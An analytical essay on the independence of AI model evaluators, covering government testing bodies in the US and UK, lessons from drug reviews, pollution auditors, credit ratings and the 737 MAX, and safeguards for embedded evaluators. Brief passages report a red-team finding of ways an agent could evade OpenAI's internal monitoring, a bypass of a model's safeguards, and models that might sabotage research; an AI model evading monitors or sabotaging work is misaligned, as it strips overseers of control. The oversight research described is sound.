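In October, the administration was planning to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House, where they would report to Kratsios and Cairncross. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) attributes this to The Information, which cited an unnamed White House official. An unnamed Commerce official added that Lutnick had invited Kratsios and Cairncross six months earlier, around the time of Burns's removal, to help manage the centre.

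On November 8, the Associated Press reported that CAISSI officials had been asked to report informally to a White House office. The story, which ABC News published as *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026), relied on two former government officials who spoke anonymously to protect current staff. It is consistent with the October report, but the two outlets may have shared sources.

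Fall's resignation and the lack of a permanent director are on the public record. Accounts of why Burns left, who ordered the pause and how CAISSI's reporting line changed depend on anonymous sources. None of these accounts describes an official altering a finding or telling staff to soften one, though the critics in the Associated Press story feared this could happen.

### The case for secrecy and closer supervision

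National security is a serious reason to keep some results private. A report on how well an unreleased model breaks into a particular kind of system could show attackers what to try and which targets are weak. Officials may also need time to protect government networks before the public learns that a new attack is possible. According to the Journal, the pause came amid growing concern about the misuse of advanced models for cyberattacks and biological weapons.

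This argument is a stronger reason to withhold dangerous details than to withhold every conclusion. The centre could say that a model's safeguards failed without explaining how to defeat them, as AISI does in companies' system cards. The argument also does not obviously justify withholding the rules of testing. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that Cairncross's office declined to hand over key documents about the August framework, despite an agreement with a nonprofit that had sued for them.

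Better coordination is a stronger argument for moving CAISI's leaders. Transformer reports that the centre was only peripherally involved in June, when the administration blocked Anthropic's newest models and delayed GPT-5.6. It seems to have tested one of the Anthropic models days before the company took them offline, but its results apparently had little influence on the decision. A White House official told The Information that coordination problems with the Commerce Department showed that the centre's leaders needed to be closer to where officials make AI decisions.

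Britain offers some support for this view. AISI's chief technology officer, Jade Leung, is also the prime minister's AI adviser, and Transformer judges that AISI has more influence across its government than the American centre has across its own. But someone in both roles could find it harder to publish findings that embarrass the prime minister.

Closeness to the president might also bring CAISI more money. It receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of the budget of Britain's AISI, according to ABC News. Transformer estimates CAISI's 2026 funding at about $15 million, including half of a two-year, $10 million loan, and AISI's at almost six times as much. Both comparisons imply an AISI budget of roughly $80–90 million.

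Kratsios has told Congress that the centre "can certainly benefit from more resources", according to FedScoop. He said the government struggles to recruit testing experts, who could earn much more in private companies. The centre has moved closer to the White House, but its $10 million allocation has not increased so far.

The small budget of the American centre, CAISI, probably affects how much it finds. Transformer notes that the system cards for GPT-5.6 and for Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models list several vulnerabilities found by AISI and none found by CAISI. CAISI may have found fewer, or it may have reported them privately, and outsiders can't tell which because its reports on American models are paused.

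The main drawback of closer supervision is that it concentrates control. Reports link Cairncross or his office to the pause in publication, the plan for CAISSI's new reporting line and the request to keep models from AISI. Together, these decisions would give one office influence over what the American testers publish and whether foreign testers can check the same models, though each decision may have had a sound reason.

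### AISI and the request to test in America first

The AI Security Institute is a research organisation inside the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, so ministers control its budget and remit. When they renamed it in February 2025, they announced that it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. Its chair said security had always been its focus, but Fortune (2025) reports that the institute had earlier invited grant applications on societal issues such as bias. The change shows that ministers can narrow what the institute studies without interfering with any particular result.

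AISI also has no legal right to test a model. Sandle reported for Reuters in August 2026 that AISI receives models before release under voluntary agreements with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and others. Kanishka Narayan, the British minister for AI, said at the time that AISI had such access to almost every frontier model, and that the government would consider regulation if it might help. Within weeks, a foreign government showed that this access could easily end.

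Politico reported that the request to OpenAI and Anthropic came from Cairncross's office. Stan (2026), in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*, reports that a British official confirmed the story to Bloomberg the next day. A senior American official told Politico that the government wanted to secure US systems before companies shared the models with partners. The official said this was "because they're American companies" and described it as existing policy for every new frontier model.

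Anthropic appeared to have complied with the request for Mythos 5.1. It announced that only a set of US organisations could use the model, and that it was working with the government to extend access to other partners. Both companies declined to comment on the request. The request was not a legal order, but Anthropic had reason to take it seriously because the administration had forced the company to disable two models in June.

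On October 11, the Telegraph reported that the administration had reversed the restriction after lobbying by Narayan. Butcher (2026) says in *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* that the change restored AISI's access to unreleased models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The White House, OpenAI and Anthropic did not immediately reply to Reuters' requests for comment, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). The reports do not say how many days AISI will now get, or whether American testers will still go first.

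AISI lost all its pre-release time with Mythos 5.1. For other models, the effect of a US-first rule would depend on how long the American review took. The table below applies the earlier invented example (2 working days for set-up, 3 for each round and 4 for reporting) to a testing window of 20 weekdays.

| Weekdays used by the US review first | Weekdays left for AISI | Complete rounds AISI can fit in |
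|---|---|---|
| 0 (both test at once) | 20 | 4 |
| 5 | 15 | 3 |
| 10 | 10 | 1 |
| 15 | 5 | 0 |

Halving AISI's time in this example cuts the number of rounds it can complete from four to one. An American review that took the full 30 days the executive order allows would use up the entire window.

A staged release would leave AISI some time. GPT-5.6 had nine weekdays between its preview for trusted partners and its general release. Under the same assumptions, if AISI had started only at the preview, it could have completed one round of testing before the general release, instead of the several it had.

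Starting later would let AISI test a version closer to the final one, but testing in parallel would still give better coverage. The joint assessment of Kimi K3 shows that the two governments can work on the same model. The United States' concern about securing its own systems first could justify a short head start, particularly for a model that has found an unknown flaw. It is a weaker reason for withholding the model from an ally until release, since AISI might find problems that the Americans had missed.

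The White House's control over early access may extend well beyond AISI. The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access* cites a CNBC report that Anthropic and OpenAI need government approval of the partners who receive their most advanced models. CNBC based its report on two people familiar with the matter. The White House calls participation voluntary.

### Pressure to approve and pressure to punish

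Governments often have reasons to want a model approved. A new model can bring investment and tax revenue, improve public services or help a country stay ahead of a rival. The British government announced a partnership with Anthropic when it renamed AISI. In the United States, CAISI belongs to a department whose main mission is economic growth. Transformer reports that some members of Congress had discussed moving the centre elsewhere because that mission could conflict with safety.

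In the June dispute over Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, government officials pushed both to restrict the models and to restore access to them. Days after Anthropic released the models, the administration made the company disable both, citing what Anthropic called unspecified national security concerns. PBS News reports that Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, had told White House officials that researchers had found a way past Fable 5's safeguards. According to Transformer, the treasury secretary and the White House chief of staff then pressed the Commerce Department to work with Anthropic to restore access, while another official pushed for terms more favourable to industry.

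The shutdown was not necessarily a punishment, because Jassy had warned the government about a real safety problem. That month the administration also asked OpenAI, Anthropic's main rival, to limit the release of GPT-5.6. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told employees that this was "not our preferred long term model", according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026).

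OpenAI nevertheless got gentler treatment, with a planned limited release instead of a sudden shutdown. A source told Axios that OpenAI had been working with the administration on the launch since before Anthropic's models went offline. That may explain the difference, but so may politics, and outsiders can't tell how much each mattered without seeing the test results behind each decision.

Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon had already given it reason to suspect punishment. The company wanted assurances that the military would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, but the government refused to accept restrictions. In early March, the Pentagon declared Anthropic a "supply chain risk". Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026) says this effectively blacklisted the company. Yet by May the White House was drafting guidance that would let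 agencies get around the designation and use Anthropic's new models.

Two courts reached conflicting conclusions about the government's conduct. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer (2026) explains in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* that in August a federal court in California found a parallel designation, made under a different law, to be unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On September 25, a federal appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation two to one. The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, but the ruling still stood in mid-November.

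The US government tests Claude, buys it and is opposing its maker, Anthropic, in court. If CAISI reported that Claude's safeguards were weak, the Pentagon could use the finding to defend its designation. If CAISI reported that they were strong, Anthropic could use the finding against the Pentagon, and agencies that wanted to buy Claude could cite it. CAISI's staff might reach either conclusion honestly, but readers would have little reason to trust it without seeing the evidence.

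## Evidence from other industries on deadlines and paid auditors

Almost no controlled studies have tested how a launch date or payment from a company affects what AI evaluators report. Researchers have studied both questions in older industries, which offer many more cases and where later events, such as a drug withdrawal or a bond default, can show that an earlier judgement was wrong. The best evidence on deadlines comes from American drug reviews, and the best on payment from a randomised trial with pollution auditors in India.

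### Drug reviews close to a deadline

In 1992, Congress let the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) collect fees from drug companies in return for faster reviews. The average review time fell from 33 months in 1991 to 19 months in 2001. By 2008, the agency was promising to decide on 90% of new drugs within 10 months of an application, or within six months for priority drugs, according to KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress*. No law required the FDA to meet these deadlines.

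*Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn, 2008) compared drugs that the FDA approved in the last two months before their deadlines with drugs it approved at other times. Approvals bunched in the weeks before the deadlines, and the drugs approved close to a deadline later had more problems on three measures than the others.

| Later problem | Odds ratio, compared with other drugs | 95% confidence interval |
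|---|---|---|
| Withdrawal for safety reasons | 5.5 | 1.3 to 27.8 |
| New "black-box" warning, the FDA's strongest | 4.4 | 1.2 to 20.5 |
| Manufacturer stopped selling at least one form of the drug | 3.3 | 1.5 to 7.5 |

If 2% of the other drugs had been withdrawn for safety reasons, an odds ratio of 5.5 would mean that about 10% of the pre-deadline drugs were. Withdrawals are rare, so the estimate is very uncertain. Assuming the same 2%, the confidence interval runs from under 3% to about 36%.

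Rushed reviews are only one possible explanation for why drugs approved just before the deadline have more problems. Reviewers might also approve the clearly safe drugs early and leave the doubtful ones until the deadline, which would produce the same result even if nobody hurried.

Three FDA employees, Nardinelli, Lanthier and Temple, replied in a letter to the journal that they had found errors in the data and that, when they corrected the errors, the differences were not statistically significant. Carpenter and his co-authors corrected their data and stood by their main conclusion.

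Later studies mostly support that conclusion. Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2012), in *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion*, again found that approvals piled up before deadlines and that the drugs approved then had more withdrawals, severe warnings and safety alerts. One reason, suggested by records of the FDA's advisory committees, may be that deadlines cut short the discussion at the end of a review.

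A different team, Downing and colleagues (2017), followed 222 drugs that the FDA approved between 2001 and 2010. Drugs approved close to their deadline had safety events at 1.9 times the rate of the others (95% confidence interval 1.2 to 3.1). But drugs that the FDA reviewed in under 200 days had fewer than half as many events as those with longer reviews. Some drugs are probably easier to judge, so a short review is not a bad sign in itself, but a decision made just before the deadline is a warning sign.

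In *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems*, Cohen, Gurun and Li (2021) found a similar pattern with informal deadlines. Regulators in several countries approved more drugs in December, at the ends of months and before major holidays, and those drugs had more serious side effects. The difficulty of reviewing a drug is less likely to explain this result, because there is no obvious reason for difficult reviews to end just before a national holiday.

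AI evaluators also have to finish by a date that does not depend on what they find. By the same reasoning, three days may be enough to test a small update, and three weeks may be too short if questions remain unanswered. The FDA is under pressure to approve drugs by its deadline, but it can refuse approval, and a drug stays off the market if the review is late. An AI company can release its model even if the evaluator has not finished, so the evaluator may have no chance to report anything useful.

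The drug studies are more relevant to the American order's 30-day maximum, which resembles an FDA deadline, than to the EU's suggested minimum of 20 business days, a kind of rule they did not test. A minimum could still become a deadline if everyone expected the release on day 21, so evaluators would need a way to ask for more time.

### The pollution auditors of Gujarat

Since 1996, the Indian state of Gujarat has required its more polluting factories to hire a private auditor every year. The auditor visits three times, measures air and water pollution, and sends a report to the factory and the state regulator. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the regulator to test whether different incentives would make auditors report more honestly (*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013).

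The existing system had strict rules on paper. Audit teams needed technical qualifications and a new certificate every two years, could audit at most 15 factories a year, and could lose their licence for false reports. No audit firm could keep the same client for more than three years in a row. But the factory chose and paid its auditor, and hardly anyone checked the work. A proper audit of a typical textile plant would have cost roughly 40,000 rupees, but factories paid about 24,000 rupees ($480), so some auditors were probably not taking all the measurements.

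The trial covered 473 factories around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers randomly chose about half of them for a new system that changed four things:

1. **Assignment.** The researchers assigned an auditor at random, and the factory had to accept it.
2. **Payment.** Auditors received a fixed 45,000 rupees from a central pool, enough to cover the work and a modest profit.
3. **Repeat checks.** Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
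4. **Pay for accuracy.** In the second year, the half of auditors whose readings came closest to the repeat checks earned 52,500 rupees per audit. The next quarter earned 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, which kept the average at 45,000.

Near the end of the trial, the engineers also repeated readings at factories under the old system, where the auditors did not know their work might be checked. For one pollutant, fine particles from boiler chimneys, the auditors had reported 93% of these factories as within the legal limit, but the engineers found that only 41% were. Nearly three quarters of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit, compared with 19% of the engineers'. The auditors seem to have chosen numbers that would pass without attracting attention.

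Across all pollutants, auditors under the old system falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the limit. The new system cut this by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. Audit firms that worked under both systems at once were 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as within the limit at factories under the new system. This makes it unlikely that the new system simply attracted more honest auditors.

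About six months after the last audit visits, Duflo and colleagues measured pollution at the factories. It was 0.21 standard deviations lower under the new system (95% confidence interval about 0.02 to 0.41). The estimate depends partly on a few very dirty factories under the old system, and it falls to between 0.11 and 0.14 when the researchers cap the most extreme readings. The share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed.

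The dirtiest factories made most of the reductions, probably because they had the most to fear from the regulator. In over 70% of cases where its own inspectors found pollution at more than ten times the limit, the regulator threatened to close the factory or ordered its electricity cut off. It did so in less than 10% of cases where the reading was up to one and a half times the limit. Honest reports therefore seem to have reduced pollution where the regulator was ready to act on them.

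### Why the trial cannot separate its four changes

Every factory in the new system got all the changes at once, so the trial measures only their combined effect. Testing each change separately would have required more factories, and the researchers expected some of the changes to fail alone. Without repeat checks, auditors could collect the higher fee and still invent readings. If factories could still choose their auditor, they could look for a lenient one even if the fee came from a central pool. Random assignment would do little good if the fee were too low to pay for the measurements.

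Weaker evidence suggests that two parts of the new system, the checks and the pay for accuracy, mattered. When pay for accuracy began in the second year, reported pollution under the new system rose by about 0.26 standard deviations relative to the old one. Auditors at factories under the old system became more accurate after the engineers had recently checked one of their reports. Neither comparison was random, so something else could have changed at the same time.

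For AI, the most useful finding is that the same firms behaved differently under different incentives. Conflict-of-interest rules and professional qualifications did not stop the false reports in Gujarat, and replacing the auditors might not have stopped them either. The 29% rate of false reports can't be applied to AI evaluations. The Gujarat auditors invented measurements in a market where almost nobody checked them, and there is no comparable evidence against AI evaluators.

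Repeat checks would be easier to run for AI, because a company can save a model and let a second team test exactly the same version, while a factory's pollution changes from day to day. But differences between the results would be harder to interpret. The engineers in Gujarat used the same equipment and methods as the auditors, so a large difference pointed to a false report. Two honest AI teams can get very different results from the same model because one of them is better at elicitation.

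Random inspections also work less well when evaluators publish few reports. If inspectors check a random fifth of an evaluator's reports, an evaluator that files 20 false reports has a 99% chance of having at least one checked. METR has published about four model evaluations a year. At that rate, an evaluator whose reports were all false would have only a 59% chance of having at least one checked within a year. Checking half the reports would raise this to 94%.

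Random assignment also works better with more auditors. The trial had 42 audit firms in its first year and 34 in its second, while only a handful of organisations can test a frontier model for a given danger. Duflo and colleagues add that assignments of more than a year may work better where an auditor needs a long time to learn a client's business. That applies to AI, because an evaluator that has just learned how a company monitors its agents would lose much of that knowledge by moving to another company.

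### Credit ratings paid for by the issuer

Companies that borrow by issuing bonds usually pay a rating agency to assess how likely they are to repay. Their position is close to that of an AI company that pays its evaluator. The two largest agencies, Moody's and Standard & Poor's (S&P), originally charged investors. Moody's began charging issuers in 1970 and S&P followed in 1974, which gave researchers a natural experiment.

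Jiang, Stanford and Xie (2011), in *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?*, compared Moody's and S&P's ratings of the same corporate bonds from 1971 to 1978. While only Moody's charged issuers, its ratings were higher than S&P's. After S&P began charging issuers too, its ratings rose by about a fifth of a rating category on average, and the difference disappeared. S&P's ratings rose only for bonds whose issuers probably paid higher fees or had more to gain from a better rating.

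*The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties* (2014) reports that agencies paid by issuers became better and quicker at predicting defaults, relative to agencies paid by investors. On this reading, the higher ratings contained more information. In both studies, payment by issuers changed the ratings, but the findings differ on whether it made them less reliable. In AI, too, a closer relationship with the company can give an evaluator better information but also more reason to be lenient.

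The evidence of harm is stronger for collateralised debt obligations (CDOs), complicated securities at the centre of the 2008 financial crisis. A CDO pools many loans or bonds and divides the income into layers. Investors in the top layer get paid first, so that layer usually received the highest rating, AAA. Griffin and Tang (2009), in *Did Subjectivity Play a Role in CDO Credit Ratings?*, examined 916 CDOs issued between 1997 and 2007, using data from one of the three main rating agencies. They compared the share of each CDO that the agency rated AAA with the share that the agency's own computer model supported.

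The agency adjusted its model's result in the issuer's favour 84% of the time. On average, the adjustments added about 12 percentage points to the AAA share. For the 20% of CDOs that did worst in the model, they raised the AAA share from 43% to 69%. Neither the manager's experience nor protections such as insurance explained the adjustments. The agency later downgraded CDOs with larger adjustments more severely, a result also reported in the published version of the paper (Griffin and Tang, 2012). This suggests that analysts were not using good judgement to correct a crude model, since those CDOs should then have held up at least as well as the others.

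Direct evidence of misconduct was much harder to find. According to Griffin and Tang, American regulators examined more than two million of the rating agencies' emails and found little beyond a few embarrassing messages. Researchers detected the bias only by comparing hundreds of ratings with the model behind them. So the lack of a document showing that an AI company changed an evaluator's conclusion is weak evidence that evaluators feel no pressure. *Credit Rating Inflation* (2025) notes that S&P and Moody's have since settled with the US government over inflated ratings of mortgage securities.

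Competition between agencies may have made the problem worse. A bank that disliked a proposed rating could pay a small fee to end the contract and go to another agency. *Rating Shopping or Catering?* finds that agencies raised their ratings above what their models supported when a competitor's assumptions were more lenient. AAA layers rated by both Moody's and S&P defaulted more often than those rated by only one.

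By contrast, *The Credit Rating Crisis* finds that layers rated by a single agency, particularly S&P, were more likely to be downgraded by January 2008. The studies used different samples and outcomes, so they don't settle whether a second rating helped. They do suggest that a second evaluator provides little check if it competes with the first for the same company's business.

Changing who pays can also replace one bias with another. *Investor-Paid Credit Ratings and Conflicts of Interest* (2018) provides preliminary evidence that raters paid by investors bias their ratings towards whatever suits those investors' holdings, though less so when the rated company's own investors are sophisticated. The same concern applies to AI evaluators funded by donors.

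AI companies currently have less reason than the banks did to look for a lenient evaluator. The sale of a CDO often depended on a particular rating, a condition written into the contract with investors. No AI company has needed a particular grade from an outside evaluator to release a model. If a law made release depend on a favourable evaluation, companies would have much more to gain from choosing the evaluator, and the credit-rating evidence would become more relevant.

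### Boeing employees and the 737 MAX

In American aviation, the government delegates part of the safety certification to the manufacturer's employees. Boeing staff did some of this work on the 737 MAX, which the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certified in March 2017. One aircraft crashed in Indonesia in October 2018 and another in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people in total.

Both crashes involved flight-control software called MCAS, which could push the aircraft's nose down without a command from the pilots. It relied on one of the two sensors that measure the angle of the aircraft to the oncoming air. On both flights that sensor gave false readings, and MCAS kept forcing the nose down until the pilots lost control.

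The Department of Transportation's inspector general, who oversees the FAA, found that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established certification process. But the FAA did not fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash, and FAA engineers struggled to combine certification work with oversight of Boeing. The inspector general also concluded that the arrangement for delegating work to Boeing employees did not ensure that they were adequately independent. The FAA accepted all 14 of the report's recommendations.

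The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) is harsher, and blames "grossly insufficient oversight" by the FAA, which it says was too close to Boeing. Democratic staff wrote it, so the inspector general's report is the safer guide where the two differ in tone. The committee (2020) also released results from a 2016 internal Boeing survey, in which 39% of the employees doing this kind of work reported "undue pressure" from management to decide in the company's interest. Plane & Pilot's *House Transportation Committee Slams Boeing And FAA In 737 Max Debacle* adds that FAA managers sometimes overruled their own technical experts.

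The case is evidence of how a regulator can lose track of a product when the manufacturer does most of the analysis, but a single case can't show how much more dangerous delegation makes aircraft. The inspector general notes that the FAA has historically had an excellent safety record, and it delegated work for much of that time. The crashes also had several causes, including design errors and wrong assumptions about how quickly pilots would react.

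This part of the comparison fits AI well, because outside evaluators also often rely on the company's description of its systems. The FAA misunderstood the software although it had the legal power to refuse certification. Most AI evaluators have neither that power nor the FAA's decades of experience with similar products.

The 737 MAX also shows a danger in lighter rules for product updates. It was the twelfth variation on an aircraft first certified in 1967, and the inspector general found that the FAA's guidance did not adequately cover new technology in existing models. AI rules that allow less testing for small updates could have the same weakness. A new version might score about the same as the old one on every benchmark but have a new tool or a new way of acting without supervision.

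### How far the comparisons reach

In each of these industries, somebody could eventually compare a judgement with something outside the evaluator's control. That is much harder for AI.

| Case | Number of cases | What could expose a wrong judgement | Nearest equivalent for AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug deadlines | 222 drugs in the 2017 study | Withdrawals and new warnings over many years | Reports of incidents after release |
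| Gujarat auditors | 473 factories | A second measurement at the same place | A second team testing the same saved model |
| Credit ratings | 916 CDOs | The agency's own model, and later downgrades | The company's safety framework, and later incidents |
| 737 MAX | One aircraft type | Crash investigations | Investigations such as METR's after the Hugging Face break-in |

A study like the FDA ones would be very slow because there are so few AI companies. Suppose that 5% of models with long testing windows later have a serious problem, compared with 15% of models with short ones. Researchers would need about 140 models in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. Anthropic and OpenAI together release roughly 18 major models a year at their 2026 pace, so collecting 280 would take more than 15 years. By then, both the models and the tests would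 be very different.

AI also lacks an agreed pass mark. Most thresholds in AI safety frameworks describe an ability in words, and companies judge whether a model has it, as Anthropic did with its staff survey on Claude Opus 4.6. A lenient judgement of that kind would not produce the evidence that revealed false reporting by auditors in Gujarat, which was an unnatural cluster of readings just below the particle limit of 150 milligrams per cubic metre. If AI had a numerical limit, a cluster as large as Gujarat's would be visible even in 20 reports, because about 15 results would fall just below the limit instead of the four that honest measurement would produce.

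Some of the most important harms from AI models may never appear in later data. A bond default is public, and investigators can usually find out why an aircraft crashed. But if a criminal used a model to plan an attack, or a model quietly sabotaged research, investigators might never trace the harm to the model or to a test that missed the problem.

Short product lives make this worse. The 737 MAX had been in commercial service for 17 months before its first crash, while AI companies often release a newer model within a few months. Suppose a hidden flaw takes an average of 12 months of use to discover, with the same chance of discovery every month. If most users move to a newer model after four months, the chance that anyone will have discovered the flaw by then is only about 28%. A record with few known failures could therefore mean that the tests were good, or that nobody used each model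 long enough to discover its flaws.

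## Safeguards for the independence of evaluators

An evaluator gains by softening a finding when *q* × *V* is greater than *C*, where *q* is the added risk that candour will lose it access or income, *V* is the value of what it could lose, and *C* is the value of candour to the evaluator. Each safeguard lowers *q*, lowers *V* or raises *C*. The safeguards that companies and evaluators had adopted by December 2026 were mostly rules on disclosure and access, which leave the company free to choose who tests its models.

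### Conflict-of-interest rules

Under section 2.2 of AEF-1, the AI Evaluator Forum's standard, the company being tested must not have organisational or financial control over the evaluator. Section 2.3 requires the evaluator to publish and follow a conflict-of-interest policy. Section 2.4 requires it to disclose potential conflicts, and a checklist includes a question on whether anyone on the evaluation simultaneously works for the company or a direct competitor.

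Transluce designed its policy to be consistent with section 2.3. Staff must report possible conflicts and may not evaluate a developer in which they have a significant financial interest, including one held through a spouse or dependant. Transluce also discloses with each result whether it has taken money from the developer's immediate competitors.

In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, Bak-Coleman (2026) argues that AEF-1 is full of loopholes. Its employment question leaves out recent jobs, finished consulting contracts and pending offers. METR could answer "No" to this question even though one evaluator in its autumn assessment of Anthropic was in talks with Anthropic about a job. By contrast, the journal *PNAS* treats competing interests from the previous 48 months as relevant.

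AEF-1 also doesn't expressly stop a competitor from controlling an evaluator. In April 2025, Anthropic invested in Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of AI models. In November 2026, Goodfire became an assessor for OpenAI. If Anthropic still holds its stake, Goodfire would have to disclose it under AEF-1 but could still do the work. The public announcements do not show that Anthropic has any control over Goodfire.

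Bak-Coleman adds that no specific question in the checklist would reveal shares given to a sister or an evaluator's worry about not being invited back. He also objects that donors to evaluators can have undisclosed stakes in AI companies.

Section 2.4 also contains a general duty to disclose relevant conflicts, so some of these gaps are smaller than they look. METR disclosed the job talks, and Bak-Coleman cites that disclosure. People involved in the project had responded to his first article by pointing him to AEF-1, which was already in use.

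Adding questions about the past four years and about job negotiations would take little effort. Excluding everyone with a past tie would rule out many of the few people who can test frontier models, because they have worked for the companies that build them. A reasonable rule would require evaluators to disclose past ties and would take them off an evaluation while they negotiate a job with the company. Disclosure does little about the incentive to protect future access, because readers already know that every evaluator hoping to return has it.

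### Evaluators inside the company

An embedded evaluator can look for problems that the company has not thought to mention. Six METR employees now have workspace and equipment at Anthropic, along with access to internal tools similar to that of the company's own risk assessment teams, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic was also in early discussions with Hugging Face about evaluation work.

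OpenAI followed on November 16 with a programme for Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The terms differ considerably. The table draws on Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* and the terms quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026). A dash means these sources give no figure or description.

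| Evaluator and company | Subject and access | People and time | Limits on publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risk assessments, with access like that of the company's own risk teams | Six people, ongoing | No veto; Anthropic can redact within agreed categories |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models work against their developers' intentions; selected models, checkpoints and training data | Six people, four months | OpenAI can request redaction of confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable |
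| Transluce at OpenAI | Quality of OpenAI's alignment tests; a handful of models, their raw reasoning and selected tests | Six weeks from early December | OpenAI can request redaction of non-public information; no results on internal-only models |
| METR at OpenAI | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, then its monitoring systems | – | – |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | Models' internal workings, mainly to help OpenAI's own researchers | – | Goodfire will publish findings as the work progresses |

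In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised evaluators "employee-like access". Mowshowitz welcomed the programme but argued that it fell short of this promise, and Transluce states that its access is not comparable to an employee's. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four organisations seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal messages on Slack.

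Apollo's evaluators can speak freely only with staff whom OpenAI has approved in advance. If anyone else contacts them, they have to involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. OpenAI told NPR that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

Two months earlier, more than 100 people had signed the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), including the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell. They set five conditions:

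1. Evaluators are meaningfully independent and have full editorial control. No frontier company owns or governs them, does other significant business with them, or makes any reward depend on their findings.
2. A company embeds several organisations with different expertise and lets them report where they disagree.
3. Evaluators can publish their methods, terms and findings, and can speak to the company's board without a filter.
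4. Companies do not retaliate against evaluators for unflattering findings, and funding continues after such findings.
5. Evaluators have the same access as the company's own highly privileged employees, except to sensitive data about customers and other outsiders.

METR's arrangement with Anthropic comes close to meeting the condition on access, while OpenAI's pilots do not. Accenture, which Anthropic pays, would probably fail the condition on independence because it also does other business with the company. The signatories include heads of evaluation organisations, who would benefit from wider access and secure funding, but that does not make the conditions unreasonable.

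Deep access has already exposed gaps in a developer's monitoring. *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (METR, October 2026) describes a case in which two researchers, from METR and Redwood Research, spent three weeks testing how OpenAI monitored its internal AI agents. They found several ways for an agent to avoid monitoring. They also learned that, when the testing began, OpenAI was not monitoring its reinforcement learning runs, in which a model learns from rewards. OpenAI now monitors every such run for models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra. An outsider with access only to the public model would have been very unlikely to discover this gap.

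The drawback of embedding evaluators in a company is that they may come to see its staff as colleagues. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, quotes METR's statement that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees, and that it shares a research centre with some of them. An accountant who had lived with or dated the people under audit would normally be considered to have a conflict of interest. Anthropic compares embedded evaluators with the examiners who work inside large banks, but a 2009 review for the Federal Reserve Bank of New York found that its supervisors had become too deferential to the banks.

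An evaluator could reduce this risk by rotating its people. If it replaced a third of a team every six months, nobody would stay longer than 18 months, and most of the team would always know the company's systems. A team of six would need 16 people over three years, more than half of METR's 27 technical staff. A small evaluator could not easily do this at several companies.

Rotation would not address Gyges's stronger objection that Anthropic can withdraw METR's authority whenever it likes. Bank examiners, by contrast, work for public bodies with legal powers. Deeper access still seems worth the risk that evaluators become too close to the company, because some problems are almost impossible to find from outside. But it makes the safeguards on publication and continued access more important.

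### Control over what evaluators publish

A company needs some power to remove text from an evaluator's report, because the report could contain trade secrets or help an attacker. Evaluators can limit that power by agreeing with the company in advance on the grounds for removal and telling readers when the company has removed text.

METR (2026) did much of this in its March review of Anthropic's sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6. Each of the five redactions had a footnote. Anthropic had labelled four as protecting intellectual property and one as protecting public safety. METR checked the labels and found that one of the four passages was commercially sensitive but contained no intellectual property. It judged that publishing any of the five passages would have disadvantaged Anthropic without greatly improving the public's understanding of the risk.

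Limiting redactions to agreed grounds helps less if the grounds are broad or if the company interprets them. Under the October arrangement, Anthropic decides whether a passage falls into an agreed category. The grounds in OpenAI's agreement with Transluce include intellectual property "and other non-public information", which covers nearly everything an embedded evaluator would see. However, Transluce can tell readers if OpenAI's restrictions meaningfully affected its conclusions, and it will give an unredacted version of its report to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

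The committee will see Transluce's results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, but Transluce is not allowed to publish them. This restriction leaves a serious gap, because one of the models behind the Hugging Face break-in was an unreleased prototype.

Apollo can publish information from OpenAI staff only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. For example, if an engineer mentioned that a monitor was off for a week, Apollo couldn't publish this on the engineer's word alone. The rule keeps rumours out of the report, but it also lets OpenAI withhold a confirmation that would embarrass it. Apollo can then tell readers that OpenAI declined and explain how this limits its conclusions.

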